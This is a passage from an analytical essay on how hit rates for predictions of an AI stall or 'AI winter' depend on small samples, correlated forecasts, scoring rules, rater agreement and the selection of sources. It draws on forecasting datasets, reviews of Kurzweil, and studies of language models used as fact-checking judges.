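This range is too wide to settle most arguments about the near future. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a 2023 forum post, counted two past winters but put only a 5% chance on another by 2030, an estimate it acknowledged was not very robust. It defined a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. The historical average of 0.029 a year implies a chance of about 18% over seven years, but the lower limit implies 2% and the upper limit 51%, so the record is consistent with forecasts of both 5% and 50%.

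Waiting for more data won't help much. At the historical pace, it would take 210 years for AI to have six downturns. The 95% confidence limits for a count of six are 2.2 and 13.1, so the upper estimate of the rate would still be about six times the lower one.

The calculation also assumes that the risk of a downturn is the same every year. That risk is presumably higher at the top of a boom than in a quiet period like the 1990s. If it has changed since the 1980s, even a precise historical average could be wrong for 2026.

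### Many predictions about few booms

Scoring predictions instead of downturns gives a larger sample, but much of the increase is illusory. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) is a Chinese study of 914 AI companies and what became of past AI bubbles. It counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous ten years.

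All 58 warnings are about the same boom, so a single event decides whether they all count as hits. Suppose ten similar warnings preceded the downturn of the late 1980s, and a scorer adds the 58 new ones. The hit rate would be 100% (68/68) if the present boom ends in a crash and 15% (10/68) if it doesn't.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

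A set of n predictions is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0, the outcomes are unrelated and every prediction counts in full. If ρ is 1, the predictions all come true or fail together, so they count as one. For ten predictions made in the same year about the same boom, 0.9 seems a reasonable guess for ρ. The ten are then worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent predictions. Raising the number of predictions to 58 still gives about 1.1.

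An investor survey is an extreme case. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one major AI infrastructure company to announce cuts within six months. A single announcement would make all of those managers right, no matter how many there were.

The worked list has the same problem on a smaller scale. Eight of its 17 predictions date from 2018 to 2024 and are about the current boom. Marcus made three of those, and Dreyfus wrote or co-wrote three of the earlier ones, so two people account for more than a third of the list.

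A correlation of 0.9 is too high for these eight predictions, though, because they name different obstacles. Villalobos and colleagues could be wrong about the supply of text while Zitron was right about revenue. With a correlation of 0.5, the eight would be equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent predictions. That is still few, and some correlation is hard to avoid because one advance can prove several predictions wrong at once. OpenAI's o1 counted against both Marcus and Zitron.

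### Whether 1965 and 2026 belong in one class

Every case belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A forecaster judging whether the AI boom of 2026 will stall could use the base rate for all years since the Dartmouth workshop, for the years since deep learning took over, or for investment booms in new technologies.

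Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM gives three reasons why early AI was vulnerable to changes in government funding. A few well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that anyone could sell. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and it awarded the money without formal competition. A policy change at one agency could therefore badly hurt the leading laboratories. AI companies in 2026 have paying customers and many private investors, so a downturn would have to have a different cause.

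They still depend on a few funders, however. Huxiu reports that the money behind the current boom has shifted from venture capital to the balance sheets of large technology companies and debt. Capital spending by four of these companies has reached 2.44% of American GDP. If all four cut back at once, the effect could be as sudden as a change of policy at ARPA, and much larger.

Someone who thinks the early decades are irrelevant can leave them out, but this makes the sample even smaller. The table applies the McMaster limits to three ways of counting.

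| What a scorer counts | Downturns | Years | 95% range for the yearly rate | In words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years since 1956, with both downturns | 2 | 70 | 0.003 to 0.10 | One every 290 years to one every 10 |
| All years since 1956, leaving out the 1970s downturn as Haigh does | 1 | 70 | 0.0004 to 0.08 | One every 2,800 years to one every 13 |
| Years since 2012 only | 0 | 14 | 0 to 0.26 | Never to one every 4 years |

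The years since 2012 are the most like the present, but there are only fourteen of them, too few to rule out an average of one downturn every four years.

Counting smaller slumps would produce more data. Huxiu's study divided AI into themes, such as computer vision and self-driving cars, and found 84 cases where it could compare a theme's funding with the year before. Funding fell by more than half in 14 of them, or 17%. But money that left one theme often went to another. Funding for AI in business software fell by 86% after 2021, while funding for the companies building the most advanced models rose from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $29.9 billion in 2024. The 17% might be a useful starting point for a method-bound prediction about funding, but it would badly overstate the chance of an AI winter. By Huxiu's figures, the largest annual fall in total private investment in AI since 2013 was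 22%, in 2022.

### The nearest thing to a census

The closest substitute for a full list of stall predictions is a collection of forecasts about the arrival of human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

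Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the named year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer for a group of experts. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

Experts made 62 of the forecasts and non-experts made 33. Expert forecasts often differed by fifty years. Experts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of their forecasts, and non-experts did so in 13 of theirs. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

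AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later attempt to clean up the collection. AI Impacts, which researches AI forecasting, removed duplicates, survey results that the database had recorded as single predictions, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing forecasts and ended up with 65. Applying the rule about repeats to the worked list would leave one of Marcus's three predictions and two of Dreyfus's three, reducing the total from 17 to 14.

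AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The first was the latest year in which the forecaster implied that human-level AI was still less likely than not, and the second was the earliest year in which it was more likely than not. This recoding changed the median date more than removing nearly a third of the forecasts had. The removal left the median at 2030, while the recoding moved it to 2033 for the first measure and 2037 for the second.

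AI Impacts did find that forecasts differed by area of expertise. According to *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2033 in forecasts made since 2000, while other AI researchers gave 2051. This gap doesn't show which group knew more, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

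Armstrong and Sotala's most worrying finding was that the 15 forecasts that had already failed had put AI about as far in the future as the whole collection did. This made newer forecasts seem likely to be wrong in the same way. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects the inference. Suppose that in 2000 one person expected AI in ten years and another in forty. By 2012 only the first forecast would have failed. Failed forecasts are therefore mostly short ones, and if they look like the whole collection, newer forecasts must differ from older ones. A collection of stall predictions could have the same bias, because those with short deadlines fail first.

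None of this can give a hit rate for stall predictions. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast that it would arrive by then had failed. Those failures don't count as successes for the sceptics, because a forecast of AI's arrival can be wrong even if AI hasn't stalled. The collection's other 162 predictions might be more useful, since Armstrong and Sotala's definition of a prediction included arguments that AI is impossible, but their analysis covers only forecasts with dates.

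### Muehlhauser's review

Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy is less quantitative but closer to the question. He wanted to know whether past hype about AI is a reason to discount present forecasts. He tracked down old forecasts, read or skimmed several histories of the field, and tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time.

He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how bad it was. For example, a 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

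Muehlhauser also thought the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems, whereas some leading researchers of the 1960s had hoped for human-level AI within decades. If so, the two downturns followed different kinds of disappointment, which makes it harder to treat them as two examples of the same thing.

Most early AI papers contained no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that many researchers may have doubted that progress would be fast but had less reason than the optimists to publish their views. A 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists gives this some support, since 42% thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away. But the six individual forecasts from before 1980 in the AI Impacts collection were all for human-level AI within thirty years. The published record may therefore leave out many of the moderate sceptics.

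He was fairly sure that early researchers had been too optimistic, but much less sure that he would have noticed at the time. He guessed that he might have believed the hype after fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists, but would probably have become more sceptical after 40 hours. He found Dreyfus's 1965 paper impressive, as Armstrong and colleagues had two years earlier, but admitted that he read it with hindsight. He called his investigation incomplete and unsystematic. He did not collect figures on how AI funding rose and fell, which anyone scoring predictions of an AI winter would need.

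### What the range rules out

A wide range still excludes some claims, such as that AI goes through a winter every few years. If winters came every five years on average, 70 years would have produced about 14 of them, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about one in 10,000. At the other extreme, the downturn of the late 1980s rules out the claim that AI funding never collapses.

The range is also evidence against predicting a winter every year. Even at the upper limit of 0.10 a year, someone who predicted every January that a winter would begin by December would be wrong about nine times in ten. A sceptic who is confident of a winter next year therefore needs strong evidence specific to that year.

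The record is a little more informative about capability. The best candidate for a field-wide capability stall is the winter of the late 1980s, and speech recognition kept improving through it. If there has never been such a stall, the upper limit is 3.69 stalls in 70 years, so an average of more than one every 19 years is unlikely. A sceptic could argue that AI made so little progress for part of the 1970s or 1980s that the period should count as one stall, which would raise the upper limit to one every 13 years.

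## How the rules for counting a prediction and a hit change the rate

Two people can get very different hit rates from the same complete list of stall predictions, because each has to decide which statements count as predictions and what has to happen for one to count as correct. The best-documented example of how much these decisions matter is Ray Kurzweil's arrival forecasts, which several people have scored.

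### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions about 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", which mostly meant a few years late, for a hit rate of 86% (127 of 147). In a 2022 review of futurists, Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86%. Luu found 4 of 59 correct (7%), or 7 of 62 (11%) with a few borderline cases included.

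Part of the gap exists because Wikipedia's list had fewer predictions about 2009 and also covered other years, such as 2019. But Kurzweil and Luu also used different tests. Kurzweil counted a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye as correct because some military units and companies had them and he had never said they would be common. Luu marked as wrong a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses. Pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so predicting a few specialised uses ten years later was no achievement.

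The number of predictions in the book is unclear. Kurzweil has counted 108 and 147 at different times, and Armstrong split the book into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil*. One volunteer rater complained about a passage that Armstrong had divided in two. In it, Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel but said local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50%.

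The rate also depended on who judged the statements. Armstrong's nine volunteers rated them true or weakly true 42% of the time, compared with 30% for a second group from a volunteering website.

Luu also objects to how Armstrong added up the ratings in a later exercise on 105 predictions about 2019. Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true". If a scorer instead averages the ratings for each prediction and rounds to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 come out as "true". Luu prefers the second method, but it can deny a prediction the grade "true" even when most raters chose it. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), eight ratings of "true" and two of "false" average 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true".

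### Deciding what is a prediction

Some warnings of a stall come from people who don't expect one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told The Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore quotes this remark near the top and reports further down that Bengio called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely. Someone collecting quotations about walls would wrongly list Bengio as predicting a stall.

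Brier scores handle hedged predictions well. If Bengio's "minority" means a 20% chance of a stall and AI doesn't stall, his score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which is good. If the scorer treats his remark as a flat prediction of a stall, his score is (1 − 0)² = 1, the worst possible. Few stall predictions come with a probability, though, so most scorers have to either count a hedged warning as a prediction or leave it out. They should apply the same rule to McDermott, who described an AI winter in 1984 but said he didn't think it very likely. Anyone who counts his warning as a hit should also count Bengio's as a miss if AI doesn't stall.

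Armstrong and Sotala put conditional predictions in a category of their own. The simplest way to score one is to leave it out of the count if its condition isn't met. Marcus warned in 2018 that AI could face a downturn if driverless cars disappointed people. The cars arrived late and there was no downturn, so his prediction counts as a miss. Thompson and colleagues predicted that performance would stagnate unless methods became much more efficient. Methods did become more efficient, so their prediction is left out. But researchers are always looking for better methods, so a sceptic who adds "unless somebody finds a better method" to every prediction can hardly ever be wrong.

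The scope of a prediction is also easy to misread. Dreyfus was right in 1992 that building general intelligence out of facts and rules was a dead end. A scorer who reads this as a prediction about AI in general would mark it wrong, because neural networks advanced rapidly twenty years later. Armstrong and Sotala's scheme wouldn't prevent this mistake, since it has a single category for problems with "some or all" approaches to AI. Scope also depends on when the prediction was made. In 1969 a stall in neural networks would have left most AI researchers unaffected, but by 2022 so much of the field used deep learning that a stall there would have nearly stopped progress in AI as a whole.

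Sceptics often say that progress has already stopped. A scorer can check that claim on the day someone makes it, so it is a prediction only if the sceptic also says the pause will last. In March 2024 Zitron said AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future", and only the second half of that remark belongs in a count of predictions. Luu left Zitron's claims that progress had stopped unscored, but pointed out that together they imply AI could do no more in January 2026 than in December 2023.

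### Predictions that help to make themselves true

The ALPAC and Lighthill reports should not count as correct forecasts of funding cuts, because they helped cause those cuts. Government agencies asked ALPAC whether to keep paying for machine translation, and they cut the money after it advised them that useful results were not in sight. Britain's Science Research Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from a laboratory, and Lighthill's report provided them.

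One rule is to ask whether the funding cut would have happened anyway. For ALPAC the answer is partly yes, because funding had started to decline before the report. Another rule is to score only what ALPAC said about the technology. That doesn't completely solve the problem, since translation programs were less likely to improve once the Americans stopped paying for them. But work continued at the University of Texas and in other countries, and by 1976 nobody there had produced useful translations of general text without human editing either. ALPAC's technical judgement therefore looks sound, whatever effect its report had on funding.

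*Perceptrons* is a milder case. Its reputation as a proof against all neural networks must have discouraged some people from working on the problem that Minsky and Papert expected to be sterile.

A warning can also prevent what it describes. McDermott wanted his colleagues to promise less so that an AI winter would not come. If they had done so and prevented it, a scorer would have to count his warning as a miss, even though it had worked.

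### Deciding what is a hit

If a scorer counts a decline in either funding or capability as a hit, every prediction has two ways to be scored as correct. Funding and capability can move in opposite directions, as they did in the late 1980s. Huxiu found that private investment fell 22% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The more common mistake is to treat disappointing progress as a stall. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year of *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress that their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. They rated the pace of progress on each measure as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

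A stall would mean a pace close to zero. If an ability in the scenario doubled every four months, then at 65% of that pace it would double about every six months (4/0.65 ≈ 6.2) and still nearly quadruple in a year.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems, show how easily a scorer could mistake slower progress for a stall. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. A sceptic could have called that a stall, but the best score was 81% by the end of the year.

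The pace also depends on which forecast the scorer uses. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the central trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Their overall figure also depends on how they average. It is 58% to 66% when they average over categories of prediction, and 75% to 84% when they take the mean or median of the individual predictions.

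Past progress is a better baseline for judging a stall than anyone's forecast. Just after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress that year than had happened. But the length of software task that AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, though by less than people expecting a leap had hoped.

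Another choice is whether to judge a prediction by benchmark scores or by the work that AI does in practice. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that trends in benchmark scores greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam used such scores to estimate the length of task that the models inside OpenAI and Google should complete 80% of the time, and compared the estimates with what the companies had published about their own internal work. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the benchmark trend implied tasks of 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That internal figure must therefore be about 12 minutes.

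This is good evidence for sceptics who say AI is much less useful in practice than its scores suggest, but it doesn't show a stall. The length of task AI could manage inside OpenAI still grew between June and October, though far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam also had hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found progress speeding up.

Practical work is also an imperfect measure, because people change what they ask for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave their coding agents longer and more complex tasks as 2026 went on. If tasks get harder as fast as the models get better, the success rate stays flat and looks like a stall. Sorting the tasks by difficulty avoids this, and OpenAI's success rates generally rose between January and August within several difficulty levels.

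Benchmarks can also suggest a false stall when they become too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks about 12 hours long half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests had few tasks left that were hard for the model. A test this imprecise might not show whether the next model was much better.

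### The worked list under two sets of rules

Nobody appears to have published scores for the 17 predictions on the worked list. The recount here is original and uses two sets of rules. It is only an illustration, and several of the verdicts are debatable.

| | Generous rules | Strict rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | A claim about any part of AI counts | The claim must cover all or most of the field |
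| Confidence | A mere possibility counts | The author must think a stall more likely than not |
| Conditions | A conditional claim counts, whatever became of the condition | Conditional claims don't count |
| What makes a hit | Funding fell sharply, or capability improved little, in at least one area the claim covers | Capability improved little across the field |

Both sets of rules use the author's deadline if there is one. Otherwise, the deadline is ten years after the prediction or December 2026, whichever is sooner, so recent predictions have less time to come true.

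| Prediction | Generous verdict | Strict verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Hit: no high-quality automatic translation by 1970 | Not counted: translation only |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Hit: language programs still confined to toy settings | Miss: chess and other work kept improving |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Hit: no useful unedited translation, and funding cut | Not counted: translation only |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Hit: little progress on many-layered networks by 1979 | Not counted: one kind of network |
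| Lighthill, 1973 | Hit: British funding fell | Not counted: one part of AI |
| McDermott, 1984 | Hit: AI winter within about five years | Not counted: he thought it unlikely |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986 | Hit: the expert-systems market collapsed | Not counted: expert systems only |
| Dreyfus, 1992 | Hit: no general intelligence from rules | Not counted: two methods |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Open until 2045 | Not counted: conditional, and still open |
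| Marcus, 2018 | Miss: no wall and no downturn | Not counted: deep learning only, or conditional |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | Miss: no AI winter | Miss: AI improved quickly |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Miss: deep learning kept improving | Not counted: conditional |
| Marcus, 2022 | Miss: larger models kept improving | Not counted: deep learning only |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Miss: no slowdown by late 2026 | Not counted: conditional |
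| Gates, 2023 | Miss: GPT-5 much better than GPT-4 | Not counted: GPT-type models only |
| Marcus, 2024 | Miss: language models kept improving | Not counted: language models only |
| Zitron, 2024 | Miss: usage and revenue grew | Not counted: generative AI only |

The generous rules give 8 hits out of 16, or 50%. The strict rules leave only two predictions, both wrong, so the rate is 0%. With samples this small it helps to calculate a Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, which gives a range of underlying hit rates that fit the count reasonably well. For a hit rate p among n predictions, the limits are

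(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When there are no hits, the lower limit is zero and the upper one simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For the strict rules that is 3.84/5.84, or 66%.

| Rules | Hits | Predictions scored | Hit rate | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generous | 8 | 16 | 50% | 28% to 72% |
| Strict | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% to 66% |

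If anything, these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the predictions are independent. A scorer who gave more weight to everyday language than to chess could also count Dreyfus's 1965 prediction as a hit, and that one change would raise the strict rate from 0% to 50%, with an interval from 9% to 91%.

The generous rate of 50% combines eight hits from 1992 or earlier with eight misses from 2018 or later, so it isn't typical of any period.

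It is also possible to start from the generous rules and change one at a time.

| Change to the generous rules | Effect | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count any later yearly fall in private investment as a fall in funding | Marcus (2018), Piekniewski and Thompson become hits, because of 2022 | 11/16, or 69% |
| Drop claims the author called only possible | McDermott, Villalobos and all three by Marcus go | 7/11, or 64% |
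| Drop conditional claims | Thompson and Villalobos go | 8/14, or 57% |
| Drop claims about one method or subfield | Only Dreyfus (1965), McDermott, Marcus (2018) and Piekniewski stay | 2/4, or 50% |
| Drop reports that helped to cause a funding cut | ALPAC and Lighthill go | 6/14, or 43% |
| Accept only evidence about capability | Lighthill, McDermott and the Dreyfus brothers lose their hits | 5/16, or 31% |

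Stricter rules can raise the sceptics' success rate. Dropping the five hedged claims does so, because four of them were recent and wrong. Removing the word "sharply" from the definition of a hit raises the rate most, because three failed predictions would then count as successes after the 22% dip in investment in 2022, even though the boom continued.

### Whether scorers agree

Written rules help only if different people apply them the same way. Statisticians call this interrater reliability. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, 2018) defines it as the agreement, consistency or shared variance among raters who assess the same subjects, expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

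The percentage of verdicts on which two scorers agree can be misleading when most predictions fail. Suppose two people score 100 stall predictions, each marks 20 as hits, and they agree on 84 of the 100. That sounds good. But if each had handed out 20 hits at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

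which here gives (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The two scorers share only 12 hits and disagree about 16 other predictions. Their hit rates are both 20%, so a reader who saw only the rates would never notice.

Some scorers now use language models as judges, as Goldblatt did for Marcus's claims. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study from the fact-checking company Lenz, tested how closely such judges agree. Five leading models with web search rated 997 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale from true to false. All five gave the same verdict on 37% of the claims. On 23%, at least two models were two or more grades apart, and on 34 claims one model answered "true" and another "false". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.77.

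The models were unanimous about half the time when most of them chose "true" or "false", compared with about one time in ten when most chose a grade in between. Stall predictions often belong in between because they tend to be right about an obstacle but wrong about its consequences. The models' confidence ratings were not much help either, since 76% of them were 9 or 10 out of 10.

The choice of judge could have nearly doubled a hit rate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of the claims "true", while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research gave that rating to 32%. Including claims rated "mostly true" raises the shares to 67% and 60%, so most of the difference came from how often each model chose "true" rather than "mostly true". The two models gave the same verdict on only 49% of the claims.

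Lenz had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so their agreement doesn't show whether they were accurate. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues that used the ratings of PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers as the standard. The researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 political claims to rate on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Relying on what they had learned in training, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect and every grade has equal weight. Web search helped some of them moderately. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score was 0.90.

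Those summaries nearly gave the models the answers, so the last result mainly shows that models can apply a verdict somebody else has researched. Nobody has done that research for most stall predictions. To judge whether Lighthill was right, a model would need figures for British AI funding in the 1970s and an account of what the programs of the time could do. The histories it would find disagree about whether there was a downturn.

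## How the choice of sources changes the rate

Two scorers who use the same rules will still get different hit rates if they start from different lists of predictions. Nobody has collected every stall prediction, so scorers work from those that historians or critics have selected or that search engines return.

A small imbalance in what people pick can change the rate a lot. Suppose critics made 100 stall predictions and 20 came true. If historians remember 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, their books will mention 16 hits and 8 misses, a hit rate of 67%. An opponent with the opposite habit will find 2 hits and 64 misses, or 3%. Both lists contain only real predictions with correct scores. In general,

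apparent hit rate = a × h / (a × h + b × (1 − h))

where h is the true hit rate, a is the share of hits that reach the list and b is the share of misses that do. If a and b are equal, the list gives the true rate on average, even if it leaves out most predictions.

### What historians remember

Historians can easily leave out a warning that no downturn followed, because it doesn't help them explain one. The librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the earliest critiques of AI in 1961. Muehlhauser stopped reading it after four chapters because he found them so unpersuasive. Taube seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play games. Anyone who counts this as a stall prediction has to mark it as a miss, but it isn't on the worked list, which contains only predictions that people still cite.

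Some forgotten predictions were right. In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote that he didn't expect many "spectacular results" from simulated nerve networks "within the next decade or two", unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He wrote this six years before Minsky and Papert published their hunch about many-layered networks, and unlike them he gave a time limit. In 1982, two years before McDermott's panel, the AI researcher Patrick Winston told *Fortune* he was worried that a fad would end in "great disappointment". Adding predictions like these would raise the hit rate. The forgotten predictions probably include more misses than hits, but nobody has checked.

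Other sceptics made no predictions that could be scored. At a discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of that time could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired ALPAC, asked how long he would have to wait and said he didn't know what would happen.

Being famous for one correct warning may even be a bad sign. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of economic forecasters to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgement. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters who had succeeded by going against the consensus had the worst long-term records. Careful forecasters rarely predict extreme events, so those who predict one correctly often predict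 them all the time. For example, someone who predicted an AI winter every January from 1957 to 2026 would have been right about the two downturns usually counted and wrong the other 68 times.

### What critics and archivists collect

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has the opposite bias. Patrick Grady's collection holds 37 predictions, the earliest from 1958. Under the rules in *Methodology & scope*, a prediction must come from someone with an identifiable role in AI, name a year or a short window, and have a reliable source. It must also be about the arrival of human-level AI or something more powerful, or about severe effects on jobs or society. A 2018 prediction that AI would stall by 2020 could meet the first three conditions but not the last.

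Grady also leaves out predictions that came true, so the hit rate is 0% by design. The title makes this clear, but someone could still wrongly cite the collection as evidence that people are always too optimistic about AI. Some of the listed failures are also debatable. In 2016 Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes under a second, "either now or in the near future". Grady lists this as a failed prediction for 2021, though Ng's sentence doesn't mention that year.

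Luu compared the list of Ed Zitron's predictions from the pro-AI Reddit forum with Luu's own sample. The Reddit user had picked some of the more absurd-sounding predictions, but Luu found the duller ones just as wrong. In this case the selection made Zitron look more foolish but didn't change his hit rate much.

One apparent miss on the Reddit list came from leaving out half of a prediction. Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise more money. Luu points out that the omission could be bias or an honest mistake, and that the list alone doesn't show which.

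Luu picked Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen, which also introduces a selection effect. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt". If so, a sample of famous sceptics will contain too many overconfident ones, and so would a sample of famous optimists. Luu recommends a less famous critic, whitequark, for better reasoning.

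AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. During a boom, a prediction that AI will stall is surprising, and an editor may want an article about it. This may be another reason well-known stall predictions are so scarce in the quiet years after 1992.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

Researchers can build a sample without relying on anyone's memory. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, started with every article that the New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million. They split the articles into paragraphs and kept the roughly 8,000 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism, and marked which hopes and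 concerns from a fixed list it expressed. One of the concerns was lack of progress, meaning that AI was advancing more slowly than expected.

The workers often disagreed, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many ticks were enough. They tested the options on another concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. Requiring two ticks produced no false alarms but missed 41% of the real cases. Accepting one tick missed none, but about a fifth of the paragraphs were false alarms. They accepted one. (It could hardly have missed any, because they checked only paragraphs that somebody had ticked.)

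Concern about lack of progress peaked in 1988, as the AI winter was starting, and then declined, apart from a small rise near the end of the period. Many of the later articles were about old disappointments. Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

These trends are measured as shares of the articles about AI. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. If coverage grows tenfold while the share expressing a concern halves, the number of articles expressing it still grows fivefold. Someone who searches for quotations will then find far more recent doubts than old ones, even though a smaller share of articles express doubt.

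The early decades are harder still to search. For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only the newspaper's short abstracts, and just 40 of them mentioned AI. The first was from 1977, after the five earliest predictions on the worked list had all appeared. A scorer who searches only for "artificial intelligence" may also miss old predictions that use other terms. ALPAC's report, for example, is about "machine translation".

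The study is a good model for collecting material, but it can't provide a hit rate because it doesn't score any predictions. Its label for lack of progress covers complaints about the past as well as forecasts. Its example from 1988 describes setbacks that had already happened. To calculate a hit rate, someone would have to reread the labelled paragraphs, pick out the forecasts and check whether each one came true.

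A single newspaper may also be unrepresentative. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises one study that found mostly positive coverage in a group of outlets from 1956 to 2018, and another that found an increasingly critical tone in a group that included Wired and Gizmodo.

### Counting statements or people

Journalists tend to quote the same experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites research covering 30 years in the United States and Britain, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. A sample of press quotations will therefore mostly measure how accurate a few people's predictions were, unless the scorer adjusts for the repetition.

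Suppose one author publishes the same failed claim 60 times, and nine other people make one claim each, of which three come true. The success rate is about 4% if we count statements (3 of 69) and 30% if we count people (3 of 10).

- Per statement, the hit rate is 3/69, or 4%.
- Per person, it is 3/10, or 30%.

The per-statement rate describes the predictions a regular news reader sees, most of which are by the one prolific author. The per-person rate is better for judging sceptics in general, because it doesn't depend on how often each of them publishes. Goldblatt's dataset has 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus, which would dominate almost any other collection if simply added to it.

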